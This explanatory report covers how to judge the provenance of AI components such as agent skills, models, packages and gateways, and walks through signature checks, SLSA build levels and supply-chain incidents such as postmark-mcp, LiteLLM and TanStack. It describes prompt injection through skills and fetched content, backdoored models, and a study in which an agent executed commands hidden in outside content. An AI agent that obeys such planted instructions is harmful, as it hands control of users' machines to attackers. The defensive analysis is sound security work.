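# Deciding whether to trust AI components: provenance checks for skills, models, packages, datasets and gateways

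## AI components and the decision to accept them

People build AI systems largely from parts that strangers made. A firm that wants an assistant to answer customers' emails will download or rent access to a language model, install dozens of software packages, connect a feed of product data and perhaps add ready-made instructions for common jobs. Each of these is a component, meaning anything made by others that an AI system installs, loads or sends its traffic through. Many components come from a registry, a service where authors publish and users download, such as PyPI for Python code, npm for JavaScript, Hugging Face for models or ClawHub for agent skills.

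NCSC NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance from the cyber security agencies of eight countries, divides the AI supply chain into data, models, software, hardware and outside services. This report leaves out hardware, which is a separate subject, and treats agent skills separately from other software. That gives five kinds of component that developers routinely accept: skills, models, packages, dataset feeds and gateways.

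### Five kinds of component

A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent follows to do a task. An agent is a program in which a language model picks the steps and carries them out with tools such as a command line. The usual example of a skill is one for filling in PDF forms. In Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), the PDF skill consists of a main file, SKILL.md, reference files, including one about forms, and a Python script that extracts the fields from a form. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the open standard for the format, requires only SKILL.md. When the agent starts, it loads just the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens. If a task seems to match a skill, the agent reads all of SKILL.md and opens the other files as needed, and it can run the script without reading it.

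A skill steers an agent and may also run code. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* that a skill's commands run with the user's own privileges. Of the 48,682 skills they collected in March 2026 from ClawHub, the largest public skill registry, 44.3% contained executable code and the rest were pure text.

A model is a set of files containing the numbers that training produced (the weights) and some configuration. A developer who downloads a version of Llama from Hugging Face to run on a laptop has accepted a model as a component. The weights shape every answer and can hide a backdoor, which lets the model behave normally until some trigger appears in its input. Loading a model can also run code. In November 2026 the security company JFrog found a fake Llama model on Hugging Face whose configuration file pointed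 to the attacker's own Python scripts. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), anyone who loaded it with the option to trust remote code would have run a credential stealer before the program read any weights. JFrog found no real victims.

A package is a bundle of code that a developer installs by name, such as `llm`, Simon Willison's Python tool for using language models from the command line. Some packages run code during installation, before anyone uses them. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws and malicious packages, describes an npm package named `mcp-server-postgres` that sent the computer's host name over the network as soon as a developer installed it. It was disguised as an official MCP server, a program that connects AI assistants to an outside tool (here the Postgres database)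 through a standard called the Model Context Protocol.

A dataset feed is data that a system fetches repeatedly, such as a supplier's catalogue that a shop's chatbot downloads each night and searches when it answers. Although the data are not executed, NCSC NZ warns that poisoned records can bias a model trained on them, or make it misbehave when a particular feature appears. A model may also mistake a passage of data for an instruction, which attackers exploit through indirect prompt injection.

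A gateway is software or a hosted service that passes requests from many users or programs to one or more model providers. Many firms give staff a single internal address, and the gateway behind it forwards each request to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google and tracks spending. Prompts and answers generally pass through a gateway in readable form. Whoever controls it can copy them, edit them, or send the request to a cheaper model than the user asked for, without access to the user's machine. These kinds of component overlap. LiteLLM, for example, is a gateway that developers install as a package.

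### What acceptance decides

Accepting a component means deciding to let it run, load or carry traffic with certain permissions. The permissions matter because the same PDF skill poses little risk in an agent confined to one folder but a serious risk in an agent with email passwords and command-line access.

In practice people accept a component by typing one command, and that command settles at least seven questions at once:

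- Is this the item the user meant to get?
- Has anyone altered it since its maker released it?
- Who made it?
- How did the maker build it, from which source and on which machines?
- Has anyone competent reviewed the source?
- What does it do?
- Will it stay the same?

Most evidence bears on only one or two of these questions, and people can easily mistake a good answer to one for a good answer to all. The `postmark-mcp` package shows how harmful that mistake can be. In September 2025 a developer copied the code of an MCP server from the GitHub repository of Postmark, an email delivery company, and published it on npm under the same name. Fifteen versions worked as advertised, but version 1.0.16 added a single line that blind-copied every outgoing email to an address the developer controlled. Postmark says it had no involvement with the package and had not published its own server on npm.

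A careful user could have checked who made version 1.0.15, whether anyone had tampered with it and what it did, without learning what version 1.0.16 would contain. According to Koi, the security company that exposed the package, the developer was a software engineer from Paris with a real name and a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects. Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with the file after he released it, and a patient reading of the code would have confirmed that it sent emails. These findings were reassuring and, as far as anyone knows, correct, but a user who thought they were getting Postmark's own package still had the wrong one. An integrity check would not have caught the change in version 1.0.16, because the developer added the extra line himself.

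Koi sells protection against this kind of threat, and its figures for the damage are rough. It wrote of 1,500 downloads a week and of tools that stay trustworthy for months before becoming malicious. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the package was uploaded on 15 September 2025 and downloaded 1,643 times in total, so Koi's weekly figure looks high and its description of months of trustworthy behaviour does not fit this package. The sequence of events is not in doubt, though. The developer later deleted the package from npm, but this did not help people who had already installed it.

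### One file from author to user

The history of a single file can illustrate most of the technical vocabulary of provenance (the record of where a component came from and how it was made). One such file is `llm-0.18a0-py3-none-any.whl`, an early test version of Willison's tool released in 2024. The `.whl` ending marks it as a wheel, the format Python uses to install packages.

The source code is on GitHub in the simonw/llm repository. Each saved state of the code is a commit, which has a long identifier computed from its contents. Because these identifiers are tedious to type, authors give commits readable labels called tags, such as version numbers. By default, someone with the right access can move a tag to a different commit.

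An automated build pipeline built and uploaded the wheel, so Willison did not have to do it by hand. Such a pipeline is a list of steps that a build platform runs when some event occurs, typically the announcement of a new release. npm's *Generating provenance statements* gives a minimal JavaScript example that starts a fresh machine, fetches the source, installs dependencies and publishes the result. For `llm`, the steps are in a file named `publish.yml` in the same repository. The pipeline authenticated to PyPI with a short-lived token instead of a stored password, which is known as trusted publishing. This moves the risk to the build platform. PyPI has to trust the platform to handle security properly, so it supports only some platforms, as snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* explains.

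A program computes a digest of the finished wheel. The digest is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and for this wheel it is a 64-character string that begins `dde98995`. Anyone who downloads the file can compute the digest again and compare the two.

A matching digest is of little use if an attacker could have replaced both the file and the published digest. A signature addresses this by proving cryptographically that the holder of a given key or identity vouched for a given digest. According to PyPI's *Introduction* to the subject, the identity may be a build workflow. For this wheel, it is `publish.yml` in simonw/llm, not Willison himself. An attestation is a signed statement about a component, and the one on PyPI for this wheel gives the file's name and digest and records that this workflow published it. Sigstore, a set of public services, issues the certificates for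 such signatures and keeps an open log of them.

The last step is a check that users must run themselves, and many skip it. ONNX, a project that makes a common file format for models, documents this check for one of its version 1.20.1 wheels. The user runs a command naming the file and the repository it should come from. Success confirms that nobody has modified the file, that ONNX's pipeline built and published it, and that the signature is in the public log. But the user supplies the expected repository, so someone who mistakes a lookalike project for ONNX and checks the lookalike's file against the lookalike's repository will also get a success message.

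The package registry PyPI says an attestation shows where a package came from, "but not whether you should trust it". Similarly, NCSC NZ says digests and signatures check a dataset's integrity only against the source, so they cannot reveal changes someone made before publication.

### Pinning and movable tags

Pinning means fixing a component to one exact digest or version, so that a later change does not arrive silently. Pinning to a digest is safer than pinning to a tag, because a tag can be moved to different code. In March 2025, attackers moved an existing tag to malicious code in tj-actions/changed-files, an add-on that many build pipelines used. Every pipeline that used the tag ran the malicious code and exposed its secrets (Lullabot, *Always pin GitHub Actions to a commit hash*, 2026). Pipelines pinned to an earlier commit's hash kept running the old code. GitHub has since let administrators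 require such pins and introduced immutable releases, whose tags nobody can move (GitHub, 2025).

A lock file does the same for a whole project by listing the exact version of everything it installs. Python's newer format, `pylock.toml`, can also record attestations, which help detect a change in who controls a project. PyPI notes that such a change may have happened if new releases start to come from an unfamiliar pipeline.

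Pinning a package version preserves its faults as well as its good code. Li and colleagues looked at ClawHub skills that pinned a package version with a known security flaw. In 57.1% of those skills, at least one such flaw was already public on the day the skill appeared. Of the vulnerable exact Python pins, 85.8% came from lists that five authors had exported from their own machines. Six months later, 88.7% of the warnings still applied.

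A pin also doesn't cover anything that the component fetches for itself. The same study confirmed 445 skills whose SKILL.md gives a command to download a script from the web and run it immediately. The digest of such a skill covers the command but not the script, which can change at any time without changing the digest.

### Five routes of attack

SLSA, a framework for securing the path from source code to user, lists the ways that path can fail. Most failures involving AI components follow one of five routes. The older cases in the table are from SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, and the Shai-Hulud worm cases are from its *Threats & mitigations*.

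| Route | What the attacker does | Known cases | Question at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike name | Publishes a harmful component under a name that people take for a trusted one | A Browserify lookalike; `mcp-server-postgres` | Is this the item the user meant? |
| Stolen publishing account | Uses a maintainer's password or token to release a harmful version under the real name | CodeCov; the Shai-Hulud worms on npm | Who made it? |
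| Hijacked build | Leaves the source alone and inserts harmful code while the build platform works | SolarWinds | How did the maker build it? |
| Malicious author | Writes the harm in and releases it through the proper channels | SpySheriff, a fake anti-spyware program; the fake Llama model | What does it do? |
| Change after acceptance | Alters or updates a component that people already use | tj-actions; `postmark-mcp` 1.0.16 | Will it stay the same? |

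Real attacks combine these problems. `postmark-mcp` had a borrowed name and a malicious author, and it turned harmful in a later release. The Shai-Hulud worms start with one stolen account. The attacker uses it to release a package version whose install script searches the machine for secrets and uses any npm tokens it finds to publish harmful versions of other packages. SLSA states that its controls do not address lookalike names and cannot directly stop a malicious producer. It calls the decision whether to trust a producer "a judgement call with no straightforward answer".

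All five routes carry over from ordinary software. The main difference with agents is that plain language becomes part of the attack, so a reviewer now has to judge prose as well as code. A sentence in a package's documentation does nothing unless a person acts on it, but *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) stresses that an agent may read a sentence in SKILL.md, trust it and act on it. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) adds that the model treats the file as trusted context.

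This alters some of the routes more than others. A lookalike no longer has to fool a careless human. Registries rank skills for a query and agents choose among the results, so an attacker can write the description to influence the ranking and the agent's choice. People fall for copies too. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *AI Skills 暗藏木馬！駭客竊取憑證、487個GitHub儲存庫遭波及* (2026) that fake versions of popular coding skills, in a campaign named TrojanPony, had reached 487 GitHub repositories by late November 2026. Hijacked builds matter less for skills, because a skill that is pure text has nothing to compile. Evidence about its build is therefore of very little use to the user.

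The problem of components changing after acceptance probably gets worse with AI components. An agent rereads SKILL.md each time it uses the skill, so an edited sentence takes effect on the next task. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* (August 2026) reports that attackers have cloned skills and later added credential-stealing code to the clones. Models can be changed in the same way. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes two models with a Windows remote-control program added after the weights, where the software that runs models doesn't read it. On 26 November their publisher updated the chat template, a small script that formats every prompt, and from then on the models began each reply with a command to unpack and start the program. A user who had pinned the earlier version would have avoided the command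 but still had the hidden program.

*Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company ESET examined 900,000 skills, and that the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000 in the first half of 2026.

One danger is not in the table because it doesn't require a bad component. Li and colleagues took 200 skills that their tools had flagged for possible accidental flaws, gave them to a live agent, and hid attack commands in the outside content that the agent processed. The agent executed the commands with 48.5% of the skills. In nearly all of these cases, the agent's own command line ran the attack before the skill had started, and only 5.0% of the skills were themselves at fault. The agent used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so the rate for current models may be quite different. But a user could have answered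 all seven questions correctly about most of those skills and still lost control of the machine.

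## What signatures and build provenance establish

Nesbitt's *Signing is for the bad days* (2026) points out that a user can't tell from the digest in a lock file whether the bytes it identifies were ever the right ones. Signatures and build provenance partly address this by recording who vouched for the file and how it was built.

### How Sigstore signs a file

Software authors used to sign releases with a private key that they had to keep secret for years, and users needed a reliable way to get the matching public key. This worked badly. PyPI reviewed the old signatures on its site and found many that neither it nor its users could verify (PyPI, 2024). Sigstore replaces the long-lived key with one that exists only briefly, which signers use after proving an identity they already have, such as a GitHub account.

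For a build workflow like the one that published `llm`, Sigstore signing goes as follows:

1. The signing program creates a new pair of keys, one private and one public, in the build machine's memory.
2. It gets an identity token from the build platform. The token is a short-lived signed message that identifies the workflow now running. A person who signs by hand logs in with a GitHub, Google or Microsoft account instead.
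3. It presents the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the workflow's identity. The certificate expires after about ten minutes.
4. The program signs the file's digest with the private key and then destroys that key.
5. It sends the digest, the signature and the public key to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, which is a public, append-only list of signatures that anyone can inspect. Rekor adds an entry with the time.
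6. The maker publishes the certificate, the signature and the log entry next to the package, in a small file called a bundle.

A user may download the package a year later, long after the certificate expired. The checking program computes the file's digest again and tests the signature with the public key in the certificate. It uses the time in the log to confirm that the file was signed while the certificate was valid. Finally, it compares the identity in the certificate with the one the user expected.

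Sigstore's keyless signing leaves no long-lived key on a laptop to steal, but it makes the identity token worth stealing. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, accepts a valid token as proof of identity, so a thief who has one can get a genuine certificate. Sigstore's answer is that the certificate is useless unless it appears in a public log, where the real owner can discover it. However, Fulcio doesn't monitor the log for owners, so they will only discover the certificate if they check.

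Until November 2026, the thief could also have kept using a stolen identity long after the ten minutes. Chainguard, the security company that found the flaw, reports in *No, not RSA-2048* that Sigstore accepted a degenerate public key for which one fixed 64-byte signature is valid for every file. An attacker with one stolen token could get a certificate for that key and a timestamp for that signature, then attach both to new files indefinitely. Sigstore's maintainers released fixes on 22 November, the day Chainguard reported the flaw.

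Signatures also depend on their algorithms, because anyone who can break the mathematics can forge a signature without stealing a key. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced, in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, and they wrote that the findings do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. Sigstore has planned a move to post-quantum signatures since at least 2025. Its plan was to let users sign with post-quantum keys first and to convert its public services later (Sigstore, 2025). Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes changes that let those services accept different algorithms, but the services have not yet completed the move. In *Quantum Proofing Sigstore*,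 Conner (2026) compared three designs and listed both the choice between them and the timeline as open questions. The size of post-quantum signatures is one difficulty, since a common type takes 3,309 bytes, compared with about 72 for the current type.

### Why the signer's identity matters

Anyone with a GitHub account and a workflow can get a valid Sigstore signature. If the workflow publishes malware, the malware's certificate, signature and log entry will all be genuine. A program that checks only whether a file has a valid signature will therefore accept files from anyone. Sigstore calls this a common failure and gives the example of treating a signature from evil@hacker.com like one's own.

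Sigstore advises users to settle three things before they check a signature. The first is which Sigstore installation should have issued the certificate, because anyone can set up their own. The second is which identity provider, such as GitHub Actions or GitLab, should have authenticated the signer. The third is the signer's expected identity, which for a GitHub workflow is a web address containing the owner, repository, workflow file and branch or tag.

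The user decides how much of that address must match. Sigstore's worked example checks a Java library called ristretto and accepts any workflow in the `leplusorg/ristretto` repository. A stricter user could require one workflow file and one branch. That would block an attacker who ran a different workflow in the same repository, but it would also cause a false alarm whenever the maintainers reorganised their release process.

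The expected identity has to come from somewhere other than the file, or a lookalike can supply the identity it is checked against, as in the ONNX example. Sigstore's *The Importance of Verification* advises maintainers to publish the expected identity in a place that only trusted people can edit. The Python Software Foundation does this for Python, with a table that lists the release manager's email address and identity provider for each signed release. An attestation on `postmark-mcp` would have correctly named its developer's repository, so only someone who required Postmark's own GitHub account would have rejected the package.

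The kind of signer also matters. Some registries sign every file they distribute. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, explains that such a signature shows that the file matches what someone uploaded. It protects users from a mirror that alters files, but not from a release that a thief uploads with a stolen token, because the registry signs that release too. A signature from the project's build workflow is harder for that thief to obtain.

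### Checking one wheel field by field

Suppose a user wants the `llm` wheel from the previous section, `llm-0.18a0-py3-none-any.whl`, and has learned from Simon Willison's website that the source is in `simonw/llm`. The table shows the fields that a careful check compares, for the real wheel and two invented ones. An attacker built one invented wheel in a different repository and uploaded the other from a laptop with a stolen PyPI token.

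| Field | Expected | Real wheel | Wheel from another repository | Wheel from a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Present | Present | Present | **Missing** |
| Digest | Same in file and attestation | Both begin `dde98995` | Both the same | Nothing to compare |
| Certificate issuer | Sigstore's public Fulcio | Match | Match | Nothing to compare |
| Time of signing | While the certificate was valid | Match | Match | Nothing to compare |
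| Identity provider | GitHub Actions | Match | Match | Nothing to compare |
| Repository | `simonw/llm` | Match | **`other-owner/llm`** | Nothing to compare |
| Workflow file | `publish.yml` | Match | Match | Nothing to compare |
| Result | | Pass | Refuse | Refuse |

The wheel from the other repository passes every cryptographic test. Its digest is correct, its certificate is real and its signature is in the log. Only a name is wrong, and a program can detect that only if the user has supplied the right one.

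PyPI makes a similar comparison when it receives a file. According to PyPI's *Attestation internals*, the identity that signs an attestation must match the publisher the project has registered. This stops an outsider from attaching their own attestation to someone else's project. It doesn't help if the attacker has taken over the project's PyPI account, because they can then register their own repository. The user's check still works in that case, because the user learned from another source which repository to expect.

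The laptop upload is harder to judge. It has no attestation because PyPI accepts attestations only from registered build workflows, and the thief had only a token. But many legitimate packages have no attestation either, so a user who refused them all could not use much of PyPI. A missing attestation is more suspicious if earlier releases had one, and since November 2026 PyPI has flagged such cases on a new security tab. PyPI (2026) describes two normal states, full provenance and none, and four warnings, for provenance that is incomplete, inconsistent, changed or lost.

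Even a passing check has a narrow meaning. As Nesbitt explains, PyPI's usual attestation is a publish attestation, which records which registered publisher uploaded the file. The certificate also links the file to a commit, but this doesn't prove that the file was built from that commit, because a workflow can upload a file it downloaded from somewhere else. Build provenance is meant to record more about how the file was made.

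### Build provenance and the SLSA levels

SLSA, the framework whose list of threats appeared earlier, recommends a format for build provenance. The list below shows the main fields, with the values SLSA gives for packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries.

| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | The platform that ran the build | `github.com/actions/runner/github-hosted` |
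| Source repository | Where the source code came from | `TanStack/router` |
| Workflow | The build instructions, and the branch they came from | `release.yml@refs/heads/main` |
| Commit | The exact state of the source | A long identifier computed from the source |
| Parameters | Settings that someone supplied for this build | A choice to make a test version |

A signed statement of this kind also contains the package's name and digest, which tie the record to one file. A user can then ask whether the build used the official repository, whether it used a commit that exists there, and whether anyone changed the usual settings.

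Build provenance is more trustworthy the harder it is to falsify. SLSA grades this difficulty in Build Levels, and SLSA's *Build* sets out what each level requires.

| Level | What the package's maker must do | What the build platform must do | What the level protects against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow a consistent build process and give users the provenance | Generate the provenance automatically | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
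| 2 | Build on a hosted platform that meets Level 2 | Generate and sign the provenance itself | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | Build on a hosted platform that meets Level 3 | Keep builds from influencing one another, and keep the signing secrets out of reach of the build steps | Tampering during the build |

Level 1 provenance may be unsigned, and SLSA describes it as trivial to forge. It can still help a team find out which source a package came from when something breaks. At Level 2, the build platform signs the provenance, so an attacker can't simply write a false record. Whoever published the fake `mcp-server-postgres`, for example, could not have produced Level 2 provenance from the official project's repository, because they didn't control it.

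Level 3 adds isolation between builds and a signing identity that the build cannot reach. Many projects save time by sharing a cache of downloaded libraries between test and release runs. Without these protections, hostile code in a test run can leave an altered library in the cache, and the next release run will pick it up. If the altered code then runs inside the release job, it may be able to read the job's identity token from memory and use it to sign and publish a file of its own.

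In both cases the provenance accurately records that the right platform ran the right workflow from the right repository, but something else got into the package along the way. In May 2026, attackers used this gap to publish malicious TanStack packages whose attestations had exactly the builder, repository and workflow in the table above. SLSA's Level 3 rules forbid each step of this attack. One build must not be able to put false entries in another's cache, affect a later build's environment, or access the platform's secrets.

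SLSA recommends Level 3 for most software releases, but npm's provenance reaches only Level 2. At Level 2, users have to trust every developer who can influence the project's pipeline, since any of them could compromise the build, while at Level 3 they have to trust the build platform. On GitHub, a project can currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared build workflow instead of writing its own, so its users also have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

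Users don't have to rely on the maker's build. Nesbitt notes that Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora take source code from a vetted group of packagers, build it on their own machines and sign the result, whereas language registries such as PyPI and npm accept finished files from anyone with an account. SLSA also recommends independent rebuilders, who build the same source on separate machines. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same file, comparing the two results will expose a poisoned build. A match is stronger evidence than a record from the original platform, because an attacker would have to compromise both sets of machines.

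### Recording how the source was made

A package built from malicious source code can still have valid build provenance. SLSA version 1.0 dropped its source code requirements to concentrate on builds, and version 1.2 restored them as a separate Source Track, which covers how a commit came to be in the repository. The evidence can include whether rules protected the main branch from direct changes, whether the required reviews took place and which accounts took part. Source Level 2 covers history and provenance, and Level 3 covers the continuous enforcement of technical controls.

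A record that a second person approved every change helps most when an attacker has stolen one maintainer's account. If the project requires that approval and users insist on the record, the attacker must also fool or compromise someone else.

Provenance helps much less against a malicious owner. SLSA explains that the repository's owner decides the expected process, and users then judge whether it meets their standards. The developer of `postmark-mcp` worked alone, as far as anyone knows. He could have set himself a process without reviews, followed it, and had a signed record to prove it. A user who required two reviewers would have rejected his package, but the same rule would exclude many honest projects with a single maintainer. A record of approval also doesn't show how carefully the reviewer read the code.

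### Trusted publishing

Attestations describe the file, while trusted publishing, which `llm` uses, controls who may upload it. Trusted publishing eliminates stored upload tokens, which are often valid for years. The Shai-Hulud worms spread by stealing such tokens. *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)* (Larson, 2026) describes credentials as prime targets for attacks on Python packages.

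*npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) describes how trusted publishing works on npm. The maintainer first specifies in npm's settings which GitHub repository and workflow file may publish the package. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token, much like the one used in Sigstore signing. The workflow sends the token to npm, which compares it with the maintainer's settings. If they match, npm grants the workflow permission to publish, which expires within minutes.

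A project that uses trusted publishing can get a Sigstore certificate with the same identity token, so it can produce attestations with almost no extra work. On PyPI, the standard GitHub publishing step produces them by default. But the workflow is now the credential, and Nesbitt notes that anyone who compromises it can publish a malicious release with a valid attestation.

The registry also has to identify the workflow correctly. Until recently, npm recorded each trusted repository only by name. When a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, the old name often became free, and a stranger could register it, add a workflow file with the same filename and publish new versions of the package. Researchers at Bloom Security demonstrated the whole attack on a package of their own. They counted more than 1,500 exposed npm packages, which together had over a million downloads a month.

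A release published this way had a valid provenance attestation listing the attacker's repository. That repository had taken over the old name, so a user who compared only the repository name with the one in an earlier release would probably have seen no difference. GitHub's tokens also contain permanent ID numbers for the repository and its owner, which would have differed, but npm did not check them.

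On 2 October 2026, GitHub, which owns npm, announced that new settings now expire after 48 hours unless the maintainer has used them, and that the first successful release ties them to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub has not said whether it made the same change for packages that had already published, and Bloom does not know whether anyone used the flaw in an attack. The exposed packages were a small group, though, and a maintainer with an old token on a laptop is probably at greater risk.

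### How many packages have attestations and who checks them

Attestations have spread quickly on PyPI. When PyPI announced them in November 2024, 20 of its 360 most downloaded packages had them, according to *PyPI now supports digital attestations*. In its review of the following year, PyPI (2025) reported that 17% of uploads included an attestation and that more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing, which accounted for over 20% of uploaded files.

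These figures count uploads, so a project that releases every week counts far more than one that releases every two years. The share of projects with attestations may be much lower. For comparison, people created more than 130,000 new projects on PyPI in 2025. npm does not appear to publish a similar figure.

The small gap between 17% and 20% suggests that most maintainers who adopt trusted publishing accept the attestations that come with it. This is good for adoption, but it also makes an attestation weak evidence of how much a maintainer cares about security, since many may never have thought about the attestation.

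Few package installers use this evidence. The *Python Developer Tooling Handbook* states that no Python installer checks attestations automatically, including pip, the standard one, and uv, a popular alternative. Trail of Bits is working on a way to add these checks to pip. Until then, the handbook mainly recommends reading lock file changes to see whether a publisher has changed or disappeared. npm users can check their installed packages by running a separate command, `npm audit signatures`.

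*Package managers have an integrity problem* (Ryan, 2026) tested whether 25 popular package managers would detect a compromised registry inserting malicious code into legitimate packages. Fewer than half used lock files that checked for tampering by default, and only two verified every package they downloaded. Signatures were common, but the code to verify them was often missing, switched off or not configured.

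PyPI's new security tab should help people who visit a package's page before installing it. OpenSSF's *Clearer Security Signals* (2026) describes the tab as part of a joint effort to make attestations understandable to ordinary users. AI agents are unlikely to benefit, because they can install packages from the command line without opening the page. Bloom estimates, from data on dozens of organisations, that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a typical developer's machine, not counting dependencies.

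## Malicious packages with valid provenance

A user who installs a package because its provenance checks out is relying on an argument with several premises:

1. The attestation is valid. Its signature is genuine and covers this exact file.
2. The attestation names the source repository and builder that the user expected.
3. The build was isolated, so nothing got into the package except what the source and the declared settings put there.
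4. The people named were in control. Nobody else was using the project's accounts, repositories or pipeline.
5. The source was sound, including the files that configure the build.

If all of these conditions hold, the user has the package that the maintainers meant to release, made from good code. A program can check the signature and the names in seconds. Isolation depends on the build platform, so the user has to look it up in the platform's documentation. An attestation doesn't record who was actually using a maintainer's account at the time, or whether the code deserves trust.

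Attackers broke this argument in different places during 2026. They hit LiteLLM twice, and in between they hit the TanStack JavaScript libraries.

### LiteLLM in March: nothing to check

On 24 March 2026 attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI. They had stolen the project's publishing token through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its build pipeline. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, the attack began on 19 March, when the attackers moved version tags of Trivy's GitHub add-on to a malicious release. Five days later LiteLLM's pipeline fetched Trivy without pinning a version, and the malicious code sent the PyPI token to the attackers. The real scan still ran afterwards and gave its normal output, according to an analysis by the security company CrowdStrike that Trend Micro cites,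 so a maintainer watching the pipeline would have had little reason to worry.

Snyk says the theft happened on GitHub's build platform, while BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* points to LiteLLM's pipeline on CircleCI. Either way, the stolen token let its holder upload anything to PyPI under LiteLLM's name. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says early evidence suggests that the attackers bypassed the official pipeline and uploaded directly to PyPI.

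The sources differ on how long the files were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, but also warns anyone who installed the package up to 16:00. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* gives at least two hours. PyPI's figure is probably right, because PyPI carried out the quarantine.

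PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads in that time. LiteLLM normally gets around 1,700 installs a minute, so PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of all installs were taking the newest version. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image (a bundle of the program and everything it needs) were not affected because the image pins its dependencies.

Requiring an attestation would have blocked the malicious LiteLLM versions, which can't have had one because the attackers had only a token. But it would also have blocked LiteLLM's earlier, legitimate releases. PyPI reports that LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing after the attack, so those releases almost certainly had no attestations either. A weaker rule, such as raising an alarm when a project's attestations disappear, would have detected no change between 1.82.6 and 1.82.7.

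Comparing the package with its source would have worked better. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, notes that the code on GitHub was clean the whole time. The uploaded files contained code that the repository did not, so an audit of the repository alone would have found nothing. LiteLLM later made this comparison for its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6. It downloaded each file, computed the digest, searched for known traces of the malware and compared the contents with the corresponding commit. Every listed release matched. An outsider could have run the same comparison on 24 March, though hardly anyone does so before installing a package.

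### TanStack in May: an accurate record of a compromised build

On 11 May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm. The malicious versions had valid attestations. The malware, a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud, spread to packages from other makers, including the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM's *Security Update* on the attack gives a total of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, one of them version 2.4.6 of `mistralai`, Mistral's Python library. LiteLLM was unaffected because it calls Mistral's service directly and never installs that library.

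The attackers used the shared-cache route described in the previous section. According to SLSA, they got in because one TanStack workflow ran strangers' proposed code with the trusted repository's privileges. Their altered code then reached a release run, took the run's identity token, and published directly to npm, skipping the workflow's conditions for publishing.

A user who checked everything in the attestations would have accepted these packages, and SLSA says that a check for the expected builder would have passed. The builds were assumed to be isolated but were not, and nothing in the attestations could have revealed this.

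### The dispute over Level 3

Several reports said that the TanStack packages carried valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations. If they were right, the incident would be strong evidence against SLSA, since Level 3 is supposed to prevent tampering during the build. The SLSA project replied that npm's provenance reaches only Level 2, which doesn't require isolation, and that a platform meeting Level 3 would have blocked the attackers' route.

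The SLSA project was right to correct the reports, which had confused a valid attestation with one from an isolated builder. The project has an obvious interest in saying that its standard was not applied properly, and any failed standard can be defended that way. But this claim is specific enough to test, and it holds because the Level 3 rules forbid both the altered cache and the theft of the token.

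Still, the confusion is understandable, because the TanStack attestations listed a GitHub-hosted machine as the builder, and a user has to learn elsewhere which level that builder meets. People who write about software security got this wrong, so ordinary users will too.

Level 3 also wouldn't have fixed everything. SLSA doesn't cover the mistake that let the attackers in, which was running strangers' code with trusted privileges. According to SLSA, attackers use the same mistake to steal publishing credentials. GitHub also lets different kinds of run share a cache, so users who rely on its shared build workflow for Level 3 would need some assurance that this workflow doesn't load anything a less trusted run could have altered.

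### LiteLLM in October: the official pipeline builds the malware

After the March attack, LiteLLM paused releases for a week and rebuilt its pipeline, according to *v1.83.0*, the notes for its next release. Its chief executive, Dholakia, listed the main changes in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*. Tests and security scans now ran in isolated environments. Releases came from a separate repository, which made it harder for an attacker to reach the release credentials, and trusted publishing replaced the stored PyPI token. LiteLLM also began to sign its Docker images. These changes were a sensible response to the March attack, because there was no longer a stored PyPI token to steal.

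The next attacker published through the new pipeline. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), written with LiteLLM's director of security, Oliver Jensen, gives the fullest account. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) adds times for most of the steps, and PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean summary, gives the exposure for each registry.

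| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 May | LiteLLM accidentally publishes the master key to an internal agent tool. It removes the key from GitHub but never revokes it |
| 10 October | The attacker uses the key to enter the tool and takes a GitHub token that belongs to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation |
| 10 October, 22:11 | The attacker runs throwaway workflows to collect two engineers' tokens, then deletes the runs |
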